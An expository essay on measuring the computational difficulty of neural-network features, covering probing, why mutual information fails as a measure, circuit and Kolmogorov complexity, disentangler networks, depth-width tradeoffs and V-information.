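# Measuring how hard a neural network's features are to compute from its input

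## Features as random variables, and why mutual information does not measure difficulty

A neural network passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a sequence of layers to produce an output. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activations, from the previous layer's activations. Researchers who study the inside of networks describe these activations in terms of features, which are quantities that depend only on the input, such as how green an image is or whether a sentence is grammatical. Some features take far more work to compute than others. Greenness is roughly an average over pixels, while grammaticality depends on how the words in the sentence relate to one another. Several research groups have tried to measure this difference.

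A network's output does not reveal how hard its features were to compute. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, give the example of a network with two outputs, one for whether a sentence contains the word "cake" and one for whether it is grammatical. Grammaticality is harder to compute, but once the network has computed both values they play the same role, since each fills one output. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, found something similar in ResNet50, a standard image classifier. Among the features present near its last layer, a simple linear readout could recover one, a response to colour, from almost any depth, but could recover the most complex of their examples only at the end.

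Much of the interest in such a number comes from simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on features that are easy to compute. Fel and colleagues list earlier findings that image networks rely on texture more than on an object's shape, and on a single pixel that predicts the label more than on what the picture shows. An easy feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere is called a shortcut. Predicting which shortcuts a network will learn requires a way to tell beforehand which features are easy.

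### The set-up

Fel and colleagues state the problem in the language of probability. They start from a probability space (Ω, F, P): a set Ω of possible outcomes, a collection F of events, and a rule P that gives each event a probability. The input x is a random variable on this space, which means only that each outcome yields an input, say one photograph out of all those the network might meet. A feature is a second random variable,

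z = g(x),

where g is the input-to-feature mapping. Lampinen and colleagues define a feature in the same way, as the result of applying some function to the input.

All the randomness in z comes from the photograph x. Fixing x also fixes z, so the joint distribution of (x, z) puts all its probability on points of the form (x, g(x)). A score for the mapping from x to z is a single number, computed from g or from this joint distribution, that is higher when z takes more work to obtain.

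In experiments on artificial tasks the experimenter picks g. In a real network someone has to extract it first, which takes some machinery.

### How researchers get features out of a network

Write f_ℓ(x) for the activations of layer ℓ on input x. In many networks a block of layers adds its result to its own input instead of replacing it:

f_ℓ(x) = f_{ℓ−1}(x) + (what block ℓ computes from f_{ℓ−1}(x)).

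This addition is a residual connection. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll the formula for transformers, the architecture of today's language models, to show that the activations at any layer equal the encoded input plus the sum of everything earlier components have added. A quantity that an early block computes can therefore stay available until the end unless a later block cancels it.

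A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a feature from activations. The usual choice is a linear probe, which predicts ẑ = w·f_ℓ(x) + b for some weights w and constant b. The standard mark for its success is

R² = 1 − E[(z − ẑ)²] / Var(z),

the share of the feature's variance that the prediction explains. An R² of 1 means that the probe recovers z exactly, and an R² of 0 means that it does no better than always guessing the mean. With one probe per layer, the run of R² values gives a rough picture of where in the network the feature becomes easy to read.

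The obvious candidate for a feature is the activation of a single neuron, one coordinate of f_ℓ(x). Many researchers gave this up because single neurons often respond to several things that look unrelated. A popular explanation is the superposition hypothesis, on which a network holds more features than it has neurons and stores them along overlapping directions in the space of activations. (Barez and colleagues point out that this is still a hypothesis, and that neurons can respond to mixtures even when features do not outnumber them.) A direction φ yields a feature z = φ·f_ℓ(x). Dictionary learning searches for a large number of directions at once. It looks for a matrix D, with one direction per row, such that f_ℓ(x) is close to zD for a vector z whose entries are mostly zero, or at least never negative. Fel and colleagues, who extracted 10,000 features in this way, solve

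z = argmin over z ≥ 0 of ‖f_n(x) − zD‖

for each image, where f_n is the layer just before the output, and treat each entry of z as one feature. The mapping g is then the whole chain from pixels through the network and the minimisation to one coefficient.

Not everyone agrees that this is the right way to divide up a network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) says that "feature" is used for individual neurons, linear directions and components of circuits, among other things, and attributes this variety to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) objects that the word can also mean either a part of the model or a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge.

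Some researchers dispute the move away from neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in a language model's feed-forward blocks are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, the most common dictionary-learning method. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, in an October 2026 essay quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

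Recent evidence also supports dictionaries. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained dictionaries of increasing size on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 reappeared in every larger one, up to 131,072. That much agreement would be surprising if dictionaries divided activations arbitrarily. However, Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* collects cases that no single direction can capture. For example, language models place the days of the week around a circle and the years of history along a curve.

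The probabilistic set-up applies to all of these kinds of feature, because a neuron's activation, a projection onto a direction and a dictionary coefficient are each a scalar function of x, and a position on a circle can be described by two such scalars. But a different choice of feature gives a different g, which may be harder or easier to compute. A score for "the features of ResNet50" therefore applies only to the features that one extraction method found.

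### Two features worth one bit each

A toy example shows what a measure of difficulty has to do. The input is three independent bits, x = (A, W, X), each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Lower-case x is the whole input, and capital X is its last bit. The easy feature is A, and the hard feature is W XOR X, which equals 1 when W and X differ and 0 when they agree. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on a larger version, with 32 input bits and a hard feature that is the sum of four of them modulo 2.

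Computing A only requires copying one bit. No single bit helps predict W XOR X, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 when only W or only X is known. The hard feature therefore has zero covariance with each of the three bits, so the best linear prediction of it is the constant 1/2, and a linear probe on the raw input has an R² of 0.

Claude Shannon's mutual information is the standard measure of how much one random variable tells about another:

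I(x; z) = H(z) − H(z | x).

Here H(z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z) is the entropy of z, the uncertainty about its value in bits, and H(z | x) is the uncertainty that remains once x is known. Each feature takes two values with equal probability, so its entropy is one bit. The input determines both features, so H(z | x) is zero for each.

| | A | W XOR X |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy H(z) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Remaining uncertainty H(z given x) | 0 bits | 0 bits |
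| Mutual information I(x; z) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| R² of a linear probe on the three bits | 1 | 0 |
| R² after adding one unit, max(0, W + X − 1) | 1 | 1 |

The last row needs a word of explanation. The function max(0, t), known as a ReLU, is a common nonlinear step in neural networks. A unit that computes max(0, W + X − 1) outputs 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, and

W XOR X = W + X − 2·max(0, W + X − 1).

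So a linear probe given this unit and the original bits recovers the hard feature perfectly. Adding one nonlinear unit raises R² from 0 to 1, while the mutual information stays at one bit.

### Why this is general

The tie between A and W XOR X follows from a general property of discrete features z = g(x). Given x, the feature takes the value g(x) with probability one, so the remaining uncertainty H(z | x) is zero and I(x; z) = H(z). *Exploring Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) gives this derivation for network layers. The entropy H(z) depends only on how often z takes each of its values, so it doesn't measure how hard g is to compute. For example, whether a random 500-digit number is even and whether it has an even number of prime factors each carry about one bit of information. A child can answer the first question by looking at the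 last digit, but the usual way to answer the second is to factor the number.

Mutual information does not measure the difficulty of continuous features either, because it is infinite for all of them. If we divide the range of z into n intervals of equal probability, the interval containing z is a discrete function of x with an entropy of log₂ n bits. The interval cannot carry more information about x than z does, so I(x; z) is at least log₂ n for every n. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves a version in which z has to be continuously distributed over only part of its range. If that part has probability δ, dividing it into n equally probable intervals gives at least δ log₂ n bits, which still grows without limit. Dictionary coefficients are typically of this mixed kind, exactly zero on many inputs and continuous on the rest.

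Digital images are discrete, so the infinite information can fairly be called an artefact of the mathematics. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) avoids the infinity by treating images as discrete, and recommends adding noise or binning the values when inputs are continuous. The resulting numbers are finite, but they still don't measure how hard g is to compute. Every feature that gives each image a different value has the same entropy, H(z) = H(x). With 256 equally likely bins, every continuous feature has exactly 8 bits of information. With independent noise ε, the information is the entropy of z + ε minus the entropy of ε, which depends only on the distributions of z and ε.

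We can also see the problem by recoding the input. Let γ be any invertible recoding of x. Processing an input cannot add information about z, so I(γ(x); z) is at most I(x; z). Undoing γ is also processing, so I(x; z) is at most I(γ(x); z), and the two are equal. Fel and colleagues give the example of encrypting every image with AES, a standard cipher, or shuffling its pixels in a fixed way. Neither changes the mutual information between image and feature, though anyone without the key would find the encrypted images close to useless. Similarly, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) note in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* that, by Shannon's definition, an enemy's encrypted messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could decrypt them.

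In the three-bit example, we can recode the input (A, W, X) as (W XOR X, W, A). The recoding is invertible, because the XOR of the first two entries gives back X, and the new input is again three fair independent bits. But the hard feature, W XOR X, is now a copy of the first entry, as A was before. Any measure that is unchanged by invertible recodings must therefore give W XOR X and A the same score, even if it isn't based on Shannon information. Difficulty depends on how the input is written down and which operations are permitted, so a useful measure has to specify both.

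The layers of a network also recode the input. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as estimating the mutual information between a language model's activations and some linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech. There are only countably many sentences, while activations are vectors of real numbers, so two different sentences will practically never produce the same activations. The map from sentences to the activations of the language model BERT is then invertible, and the activations hold exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence itself. Under this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, because a better probe gives a tighter lower bound on the mutual information. In the paper's experiments, the estimates for parts of speech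 were higher from BERT than from a baseline without sentence context in only five of eleven languages.

*Pareto Probing* (2020) accepts the argument. A probe's accuracy alone is informative about the sentence but not about the activations, which is why researchers restrict their probes, usually to linear ones. A linear probe on the raw bits is a bad estimator of mutual information, since it gives 0 for W XOR X when the true value is one bit, but the same restriction brings it closer to measuring difficulty. Pimentel and colleagues call for a formal definition of "ease of extraction", and Xu and colleagues had proposed one candidate, V-information, which counts only the information that a limited set of prediction rules can extract.

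### What a difficulty score could be about

"How hard is this feature to compute?" is still an ambiguous question, because the score could attach to any of three objects.

Difficulty could be defined for the function g alone, regardless of which inputs are common. It would then be the smallest number of elementary operations needed to compute g correctly on every possible input. By that standard, W XOR X always requires a nonlinear step, since no weighted sum of the bits equals it on every input.

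Difficulty could instead be defined for g on a given distribution of inputs, in which case it may change with the distribution. If X is 0 in every input that occurs, W XOR X equals W, and copying W suffices. If A agrees with W XOR X on 95% of inputs, copying A predicts the hard feature with 95% accuracy, so a measure that tolerates small errors will rate W XOR X as nearly easy. On independent bits, the same copy is right half the time. This is a simple example of a shortcut, and a difficulty score measured on training data may therefore not hold after the data change.

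Difficulty could also be a property of how one particular network computes g. Lampinen and colleagues note that XOR can be constructed in more than one natural way. One network may combine "W or X" with "not both", while another combines "W without X" with "X without W". Their outputs will be identical, but their intermediate quantities will differ. A network may also compute an easy feature late, or carry it for many layers in a form that a linear probe cannot read. A score that follows a feature through the layers therefore describes how this network computes it, and matches the difficulty of g only if that computation is close to the shortest possible. Fel and colleagues explicitly make this assumption for their own layer-based score. They assume that each layer encodes the feature in the form best suited to a linear probe at that depth, and warn that the score may overestimate the feature's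 complexity if this is false.

For some features the distinction hardly matters. Lampinen and colleagues remark that their four-bit sum is harder than a single bit by several overlapping standards: the depth and width of the smallest ReLU network that computes it, the number of training updates a network needs to learn it, and the number of examples it needs to generalise. The depth and width depend only on g, the number of examples also depends on the input distribution, and the number of updates depends on both of these as well as the network and its training method. These standards may not agree for a feature found in a photograph classifier.

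## Counting steps: circuits, programs and nonlinear layers

Computer scientists were measuring the difficulty of functions long before anyone trained a deep network. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, an early meeting on artificial intelligence, called for "a theory of the complexity of functions" and mentioned partial results by Claude Shannon (quoted by Fel and colleagues). Shannon counted the steps in the shortest computation of a function. We can do the same for neural networks by counting layers instead of logic gates. The main problem in both cases is that we can rarely know whether a computation is the shortest.

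### Circuits

A Boolean circuit is a set of gates wired together without loops. Each gate takes one or two bits and outputs a single bit, such as their AND or XOR. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. The circuit complexity of a function g is the size of the smallest circuit that computes g correctly on every input.

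Parity extends XOR to n bits and equals 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Replacing two bits with their XOR doesn't change the parity of the whole string, so n − 1 XOR gates are enough. No circuit of two-input gates can use fewer, because the output depends on all n bits and each gate merges only two wires into one. If the gates are arranged in a balanced binary tree, the depth is log₂ n, rounded up. For 32 bits, that makes 31 gates and a depth of 5.

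Most functions are far harder, as Shannon showed in 1949 by counting. A function on n bits assigns 0 or 1 to each of 2ⁿ inputs, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) functions. In a circuit with s gates, each gate performs one of 16 possible two-input operations and takes its inputs from at most n + s places. The number of such circuits is therefore at most

(16(n + s)²)^s,

which is no more than 2^(s(2 log₂ s + 6)) when s is at least n. If s = 2ⁿ/(2n), this exponent is below 2ⁿ for every n above 4, and the gap widens so quickly that circuits of this size soon cover only a vanishing share of all functions. A more careful count, which treats circuits as the same if they differ only in how we number their gates, raises the bound to about 2ⁿ/n. For 32 bits, a typical function needs about 134 million gates, against 31 for parity.

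In principle, we can compute circuit complexity by trying every circuit with one gate, then every circuit with two, and so on, checking each against all 2ⁿ inputs until one works. This is infeasible in practice, since the formula above gives roughly 10¹⁴⁹ candidates for 32 inputs and 31 gates. Usually we only have a circuit that somebody found. If it has s gates, the complexity is at most s. To show that it is exactly s, we would have to prove that no smaller circuit works.

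For parity the proof took one sentence, but in general such proofs are very hard to find. *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) describes the state of the problem for threshold circuits, which resemble neural networks in that each gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. As of August 2026, nobody had exhibited a function that depth-3 threshold circuits cannot compute with a reasonable number of gates but circuits of some larger fixed depth can. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that, if good pseudorandom functions exist, most known proof techniques cannot prove such limits for circuits powerful enough to compute those functions. Threshold circuits of depth 4 are probably powerful enough.

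A trained network is also a circuit, but not necessarily the shortest one that computes a given feature. The number of steps ResNet50 takes to compute a feature is therefore only an upper limit on the feature's difficulty.

### Programs

The Kolmogorov complexity of g is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs g(x) given x. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter for the other language. Parity takes a line or two of code for any number of input bits, but most functions on 32 bits have no program much shorter than a table of their 2³² values.

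No program can compute this length for every function. Suppose one could. Then a second program could use it to go through all functions on finitely many bits in a fixed order, stop at the first whose Kolmogorov complexity exceeds a million bits, and compute that function. Such a function exists because only finitely many programs have a million bits or fewer. But the second program consists of the first one, a loop and the number one million, so it can be much shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the function's complexity. (If the first program is very long, a number larger than a million leads to the same contradiction.) Trying programs in order of length doesn't work either, because some never stop and no general method can identify which. As with circuits, any program that computes the function gives an upper bound.

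A further drawback is that Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Take the two questions about a 500-digit number from before: whether it is even, and whether it has an even number of prime factors. Both have short programs, since trial division takes only a few lines, but trial division may need around 10²⁵⁰ steps. Leonid Levin's variant charges for time as well:

Kt(g) = the minimum, over programs p that compute g, of [length of p + log₂(running time of p)],

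where the running time is that on the slowest input. Doubling the time costs as much as one more bit of code. Trial division on 500-digit numbers then pays about 830 bits for its running time, while checking the last digit pays about ten. Faster factoring methods reduce the charge but need longer programs.

Including running time in the score also makes the measure computable when g has finitely many inputs. A program that stores the table of g has some score B. Any program with a lower score must be shorter than B bits and finish within 2^B steps, so we can run every program shorter than B bits for 2^B steps on each input and keep the one that computes g with the lowest score. This search always ends, but it is impractical for a feature of photographs, because B is larger than the size of the table in bits and the table would have one entry for every possible photograph.

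### Counting only the nonlinear steps

Neural networks work with real numbers, so counting their steps requires a different list of elementary operations. Janik and Witaszczyk (2020), in *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*, argue that linear maps should not count as steps. A chain of linear maps equals a single linear map, so counting each one would make the total depend on how the chain is written. In a ReLU network, this leaves only the switching to count, where each unit outputs either a linear function of its inputs or zero, depending on the input.

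One measure inspired by circuit complexity scores a trained network by how unpredictably its units switch on and off, rather than by searching for the shortest computation. Let Z be 1 when a unit is on and 0 when it is off. The unit's score is the entropy of Z over the data, which is zero for a unit that is always on or always off. In the three-bit example, the unit max(0, W + X − 1) that helps compute W XOR X scores 0.81 bits, while copying A requires no switching. A layer's score is the joint entropy of all its switches, so two units that always switch together count only once.

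This score is practical because it needs only the activations of one network. But it describes a whole layer, which may carry thousands of features, and it includes any switching the network didn't need. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) scored particular features in *Interpreting and Disentangling Feature Components of Various Complexity from DNNs*. They returned to finding the smallest number of steps, but counted one whole layer of ReLU units as a step.

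### Disentangler networks

Ren and colleagues take the activations f(x) of one layer of a trained network and split them into a sum:

f(x) = c⁽¹⁾(x) + c⁽²⁾(x) + … + c⁽ᴸ⁾(x) + Δf(x).

The component c⁽ˡ⁾ has complexity order l, meaning a network with l nonlinear layers can compute it but one with l − 1 cannot. Δf is what remains after order L. f(x) is a vector of many activations, but the same method works for a single scalar feature.

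For instance, let z = A + 2·(W XOR X) in the three-bit example. The A term is linear, so it has order 0, and it accounts for 20% of the variance of z. The XOR term needs one layer of ReLU units, so it has order 1, and it accounts for the other 80%. A feature can combine terms of different orders, so it has a profile, which gives the share of its variance at each order.

For a real network nobody knows the components in advance, so Ren and colleagues estimate them by imitation. They train a "disentangler" network Φ⁽ˡ⁾, which has exactly l ReLU layers, to reproduce the activations from the same input x with the smallest squared error,

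E‖f(x) − Φ⁽ˡ⁾(x)‖².

The component c⁽ˡ⁾ = Φ⁽ˡ⁾ − Φ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ is the improvement from one disentangler to the next, and its share of the variance of f is ρ⁽ˡ⁾ = Var[c⁽ˡ⁾] / Var[f]. Training a disentangler for every depth would take too much computation, so the experiments used six, with 4, 7, 13, 25, 49 and 97 ReLU layers. Each component therefore covers a range of orders. The one labelled 7 is Φ⁽⁷⁾ − Φ⁽⁴⁾ and covers orders 5 to 7, the one labelled 97 covers orders 50 to 97, and the one labelled 4 includes everything linear.

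The shares add up in the toy example because A and W XOR X are uncorrelated. They may not add up for trained disentanglers, whose successive improvements may overlap or partly cancel. The profile is best used to compare networks, which is why Ren and colleagues applied the same set of disentanglers to every network.

### What the profiles showed

They began with tasks whose difficulty they could control. For "Task-n", they built a network with n ReLU layers and random weights, then trained a second network to reproduce its output. They repeated this for n = 0, 2, 8, 26 and 80 and measured the profile of each second network. As one would hope, networks that had learned the deeper tasks generally had more of their variance in high-order components. However, n is only an upper bound on a task's difficulty, because a much shallower network may be able to compute the same function as a random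 80-layer one.

Ren and colleagues then trained ResNet image classifiers with 8, 14, 20, 32 and 44 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using between 200 and 5,000 training images. More images led to slightly more complex features, but the profiles were very similar. When they turned the components back into pictures, the low-order components mostly showed an object's general shape, and the high-order ones showed finer detail and noise.

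The number of training images had a much clearer effect on what they call reliability. A part of a feature is reliable if independently trained networks share it, meaning that a linear map can translate each network's version into the others'. They compared each classifier with two ResNet-44s, trained on all of CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, and measured the reliable share of the variance. Classifiers trained on more images had more reliable features. Some of this is to be expected, because the two reference networks had seen all the data, so reliability partly measures how much a classifier resembles one trained on all the data.

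They also measured how useful each component was. They calculated its Shapley value, which is its average effect on the training loss over all possible orders of adding the components, and divided this by the component's standard deviation. Simple components were the most useful for their size in the 8- and 14-layer networks, while medium-order components were the most useful in the deeper networks. Replacing the original activations with the output of the seven-layer disentangler even raised accuracy on test images, possibly because much of what the disentangler could not reproduce was noise.

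Pruning and quantising a ResNet-32 to make it smaller left its profile and reliability about the same. Distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one, produced a network with more low-order components. But the distilled network had only seven ReLU layers, so by definition its features could not have an order above seven.

### Predicting accuracy from the profile

Finally, Ren and colleagues predict a network's accuracy from its profile. They use a linear regression on eight numbers per network, the reliable and unreliable shares of the variance at 4, 7, 13 and 25 layers. On CIFAR-10, they fitted it to 20 of their 25 classifiers, tested it on the other five, and repeated this 1,000 times with different splits. For two datasets with finer categories, one of birds and one of dogs, they had only 12 networks each and held out one at a time for testing.

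| Images | Networks | Mean error of predicted accuracy | Range of actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 2.73 points | 28.73% to 72.83% |
| CUB200-2011 (birds) | 12 | 5.66 points | 28.18% to 56.18% |
| Stanford Dogs | 12 | 3.26 points | 9.37% to 37.95% |

They take the small errors as evidence of a strong connection between feature complexity and performance. I think the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the CIFAR-10 classifiers differ mainly in how many images they were trained on.

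Based on the accuracies in the paper's appendix, predicting each network's accuracy from the average for its number of training images gives an error of only about 1 to 1.3 points, smaller than the regression's error. The number of images barely changed the complexity profiles but clearly changed reliability, which is one of the regression's inputs. So the regression's predictions may depend mostly on the amount of training data, and little on complexity order. For birds and dogs, the regression fits nine numbers (eight weights and a constant) to 11 networks, which makes it hard to tell a real relationship from chance.

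### Width can replace depth

The definition of order has a more basic problem: it sets no limit on width, the number of units in each layer. Mathematicians have known since the late 1980s that a single hidden layer, if wide enough, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like. So if we allow a small error, every continuous feature has order 0 or 1.

Requiring exact computation hardly helps. A ReLU network always computes a continuous piecewise linear function, and every such function is a sum of terms of the form ±max(a₁, …, a_N), where each aᵢ is linear in the input plus a constant. A network deep enough to compute these maxima can therefore compute any feature. Taking the maxima in pairs requires log₂ N layers, rounded up. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 input values, this limits every feature to order 12 at most, far below the 97 layers of the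 deepest disentangler. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, October 2026) proved that two hidden layers are enough for any N. Since one hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers, the only exact orders are 0, 1 and 2.

*Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives an explicit two-layer network for the maximum of N numbers, with widths that grow as N² in the first layer and 2^(O(N log N)) in the second. For ten numbers, the formula gives 56 units in the first layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second. The tournament needs four layers but only about 30 units in total. A smaller two-layer network may exist, but the example shows why order is meaningful only with a limit on width.

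A zigzag function shows how depth can substitute for width. The "tent" function rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the second half, and two ReLU units can compute it. Applying it ten times in a row gives a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces, which takes ten layers of two units each. A single hidden layer with w units can produce at most w + 1 pieces, so it needs at least 1,023 units to compute the same zigzag. Matus Telgarsky proved a general version of this result. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents it, for every large enough L there is a function that a network with on the order of L² layers computes exactly, but that networks with at most L layers and 2^L units cannot closely approximate.

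More recent theorems give similar results for other functions. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) constructs functions of n bits that a network of depth d and width w can compute exactly only if w^d ≥ 2ⁿ, up to a constant factor. With 32 bits, a network of depth 8 needs a width of about 16, one of depth 4 about 256, and one of depth 2 about 65,000. Safran proved that each added layer can save exponentially many units, even when the shallower network only has to get the average squared error below 1/24 for a function with values between 0 and 1. However, the inputs in Safran's construction lie exponentially far from the origin, and Krishnan and Mossel's bound depends on exact outputs. Neither theorem shows that features of photographs behave this way.

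A usable definition therefore has to specify the number of layers, the width allowed and the error tolerated. The disentanglers have fixed widths of 128, 256 and 512 channels in successive parts of the network. (The channels of a convolutional layer are the values it computes at each position in the image.) The orders that Ren and colleagues report apply to networks of roughly that shape.

### When a disentangler fails to fit

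Even at a fixed width, a poor fit does not prove that a feature is complex. If a seven-layer disentangler misses part of a feature, either no seven-layer network of that width can compute the whole feature, or one can but training did not find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the same distinction when it describes Telgarsky's result as a theorem about approximation, not optimization.

Parity is easy to compute but hard to learn. A single hidden layer with 32 units can compute the parity of 32 bits exactly by adding up the bits and applying a zigzag function to the sum. But a prediction that uses only 31 of the bits does no better than chance, so training gets almost no signal until the network uses all 32. A disentangler that failed to learn parity would assign it too high an order.

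Ren and colleagues' experiments show signs of this. ResNet-8 has only seven ReLU layers before its final classifier, so its features cannot have an order above 7. Yet they also report components labelled as orders 13 to 97 for ResNet-8, and compare their usefulness with that of its simple components. In the Task-n experiments, they measured networks with 19 ReLU layers, but the profiles extend to order 49. Any variance in the components above these limits must come from differences in how well the disentanglers fit. A deeper disentangler also has more weights, and may fit better for that reason alone.

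Ren and colleagues tested the effect of width by measuring the profile of a network trained on Task-26 with six sets of disentanglers. The widest had 32 times as many channels as the narrowest. The profiles were similar, and Ren and colleagues say this proves that the method is trustworthy.

The test is some evidence that the disentanglers were not trading width for depth. For the zigzag function, one layer with 64 units can replace six layers with two units each. If the disentanglers had been making a similar trade, the wider ones should have moved variance to lower orders. But the test covers one network on one artificial task, and the profile could also stay the same for reasons unrelated to difficulty. All the disentanglers may have had the same trouble in training. Convolution could also explain the result, because each convolutional layer usually combines only neighbouring positions,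 so a shallow disentangler cannot compare distant parts of an image however many channels it has. A feature that checks whether two opposite corners have the same colour would then get a high order, even though the comparison itself is easy.

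## Information that a limited decoder can use

Shannon's entropy H(z) is the smallest average loss that any predictor of z can achieve, and H(z | x) is the smallest average loss when the predictor also has x. Both definitions allow any prediction rule, however long it takes to run. Xu and colleagues use the same loss but allow only rules from a chosen set, V. Their measure, V-information, gives A and W XOR X different scores when V contains only linear rules.

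### The definition

A prediction rule r takes the input x and outputs a probability distribution over the values of z. The probability it gives to the value z, or the probability density if z is continuous, is written r(z | x). The rule also accepts an empty input, ∅, for which it outputs a distribution r(z | ∅) without any information about x. Its loss is −log r(z | x), evaluated at the true value of z. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is one bit if the rule gives the true value a probability of 1/2, and three bits if it gives 1/8.

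The predictive family V is the set of rules that the decoder may use, such as all linear regressions or all networks with one hidden layer of 100 units. It determines two entropies and their difference:

H_V(z) = inf over r in V of E[−log r(z | ∅)]

H_V(z | x) = inf over r in V of E[−log r(z | x)]

I_V(x → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | x).

Here "inf" means the lowest average loss that rules in V can reach or approach, so V-information is the amount by which access to x lowers that loss.

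V must meet one condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If some rule in V outputs the distribution P for some input, V must also contain a rule that outputs P for every input and for ∅. The decoder can therefore always ignore x.

Without this condition, V-information can be negative. Suppose the decoder predicts W XOR X from the three raw bits with a weighted sum aA + bW + cX and no constant term. The best such rule is (A + W + X)/4, which has a mean squared error of 5/16. Always guessing 1/2 has an error of only 1/4, but no weighted sum without a constant can do this, because it must predict 0 when all three bits are 0. Access to the input would then seem to make prediction worse. Adding a constant term solves the problem, since the decoder can set the weights to zero and keep the constant. (Xu and colleagues and Fel and colleagues both leave the constant out of their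 linear formula, which is harmless if the activations and the feature have a mean of zero.)

V-information also describes only the best rule in V, which may not be the rule a system follows. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example of two systems that each have one bit of V-information about a target, but one is always right and the other is wrong half the time. Similarly, the V-information in a layer's activations measures what a decoder could read from them, whether or not the network's later layers read it.

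### Properties

If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. For any input x, a rule's average loss is the entropy of the true distribution of z given x, plus a penalty for the mismatch between the rule's output and that distribution. The penalty is never negative, and an unrestricted V always contains a rule that makes it zero.

V-information is never negative, because optional ignorance lets the decoder ignore x and make the best prediction it could make without it. It is zero when x and z are independent, because x then can't improve that prediction.

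Unlike mutual information, V-information can depend on which variable is predicted from the other. A computer can multiply two 250-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a fast method for recovering the primes from their product on an ordinary computer. If V contains only fast rules, the primes carry far more V-information about the product than the product does about the primes. This asymmetry is useful for measuring features because the aim is to find how hard it is to compute a feature from the image, and there is no need to reconstruct the image from that one number.

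Enlarging V cannot raise H_V(z) or H_V(z | x), because a minimum over more rules is at most as high. V-information is the difference between these two quantities, so enlarging V does not necessarily increase it.

For a counterexample, take a family of overconfident rules for predicting A. The rules may use the input in any way, but the probability they give to A = 1 must be either 0.01 or 0.99. Without the input, the decoder is badly wrong half the time, and its average loss is 3.33 bits. With the input, it can always put 0.99 on the right value and lose only 0.01 bits. The V-information is 3.31 bits, although A has an entropy of only one bit. If we now enlarge V to contain every rule, the two losses fall to 1 and 0, and the V-information drops to one bit. (If the overconfident rules had to use probabilities of 0 and 1, the loss without the input would be infinite. *What Bayesian Updating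 Presupposes* warns that infinite losses can leave the subtraction undefined.)

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, state that a larger family has at least as much V-information as a smaller one if both can match the overall distribution of z. Both families then have the same loss without the input, so enlarging the family can lower only the loss with the input.

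### Linear decoders and R²

For linear decoders, V-information reduces to a familiar formula. Let each rule output a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a variance of 1/2. With the input, the centre of the curve is a linear prediction ẑ = w·x + b, and without it the centre is a constant μ. The density of this curve at z is (1/√π)·exp(−(z − ẑ)²), so with natural logarithms the loss is

−log r(z | x) = (z − ẑ)² + ½ log π.

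Minimising the loss is therefore the same as minimising squared error. Without the input, the best constant is the mean of z, and its mean squared error is Var(z). With the input, the best rule is ordinary least-squares regression. The term ½ log π appears in both entropies and cancels:

I_V(x → z) = Var(z) − min E[(z − ẑ)²] = Var(z)·R².

The variance of 1/2 is only a convention. A fixed variance of σ² would give Var(z)·R²/(2σ²), which changes every score by the same factor.

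Under this formula, V-information depends on the feature's scale, so multiplying z by 10 multiplies its V-information by 100. Comparing two features fairly requires giving them the same variance or dividing the variance out, which leaves R². *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) divides out the variance when measuring how well one layer's activations predict another's. Fixing the width of the decoder's bell curve also keeps the score finite. If the decoder could choose the width, the score would be ½ log(1/(1 − R²)), which is infinite for any feature that the decoder predicts perfectly.

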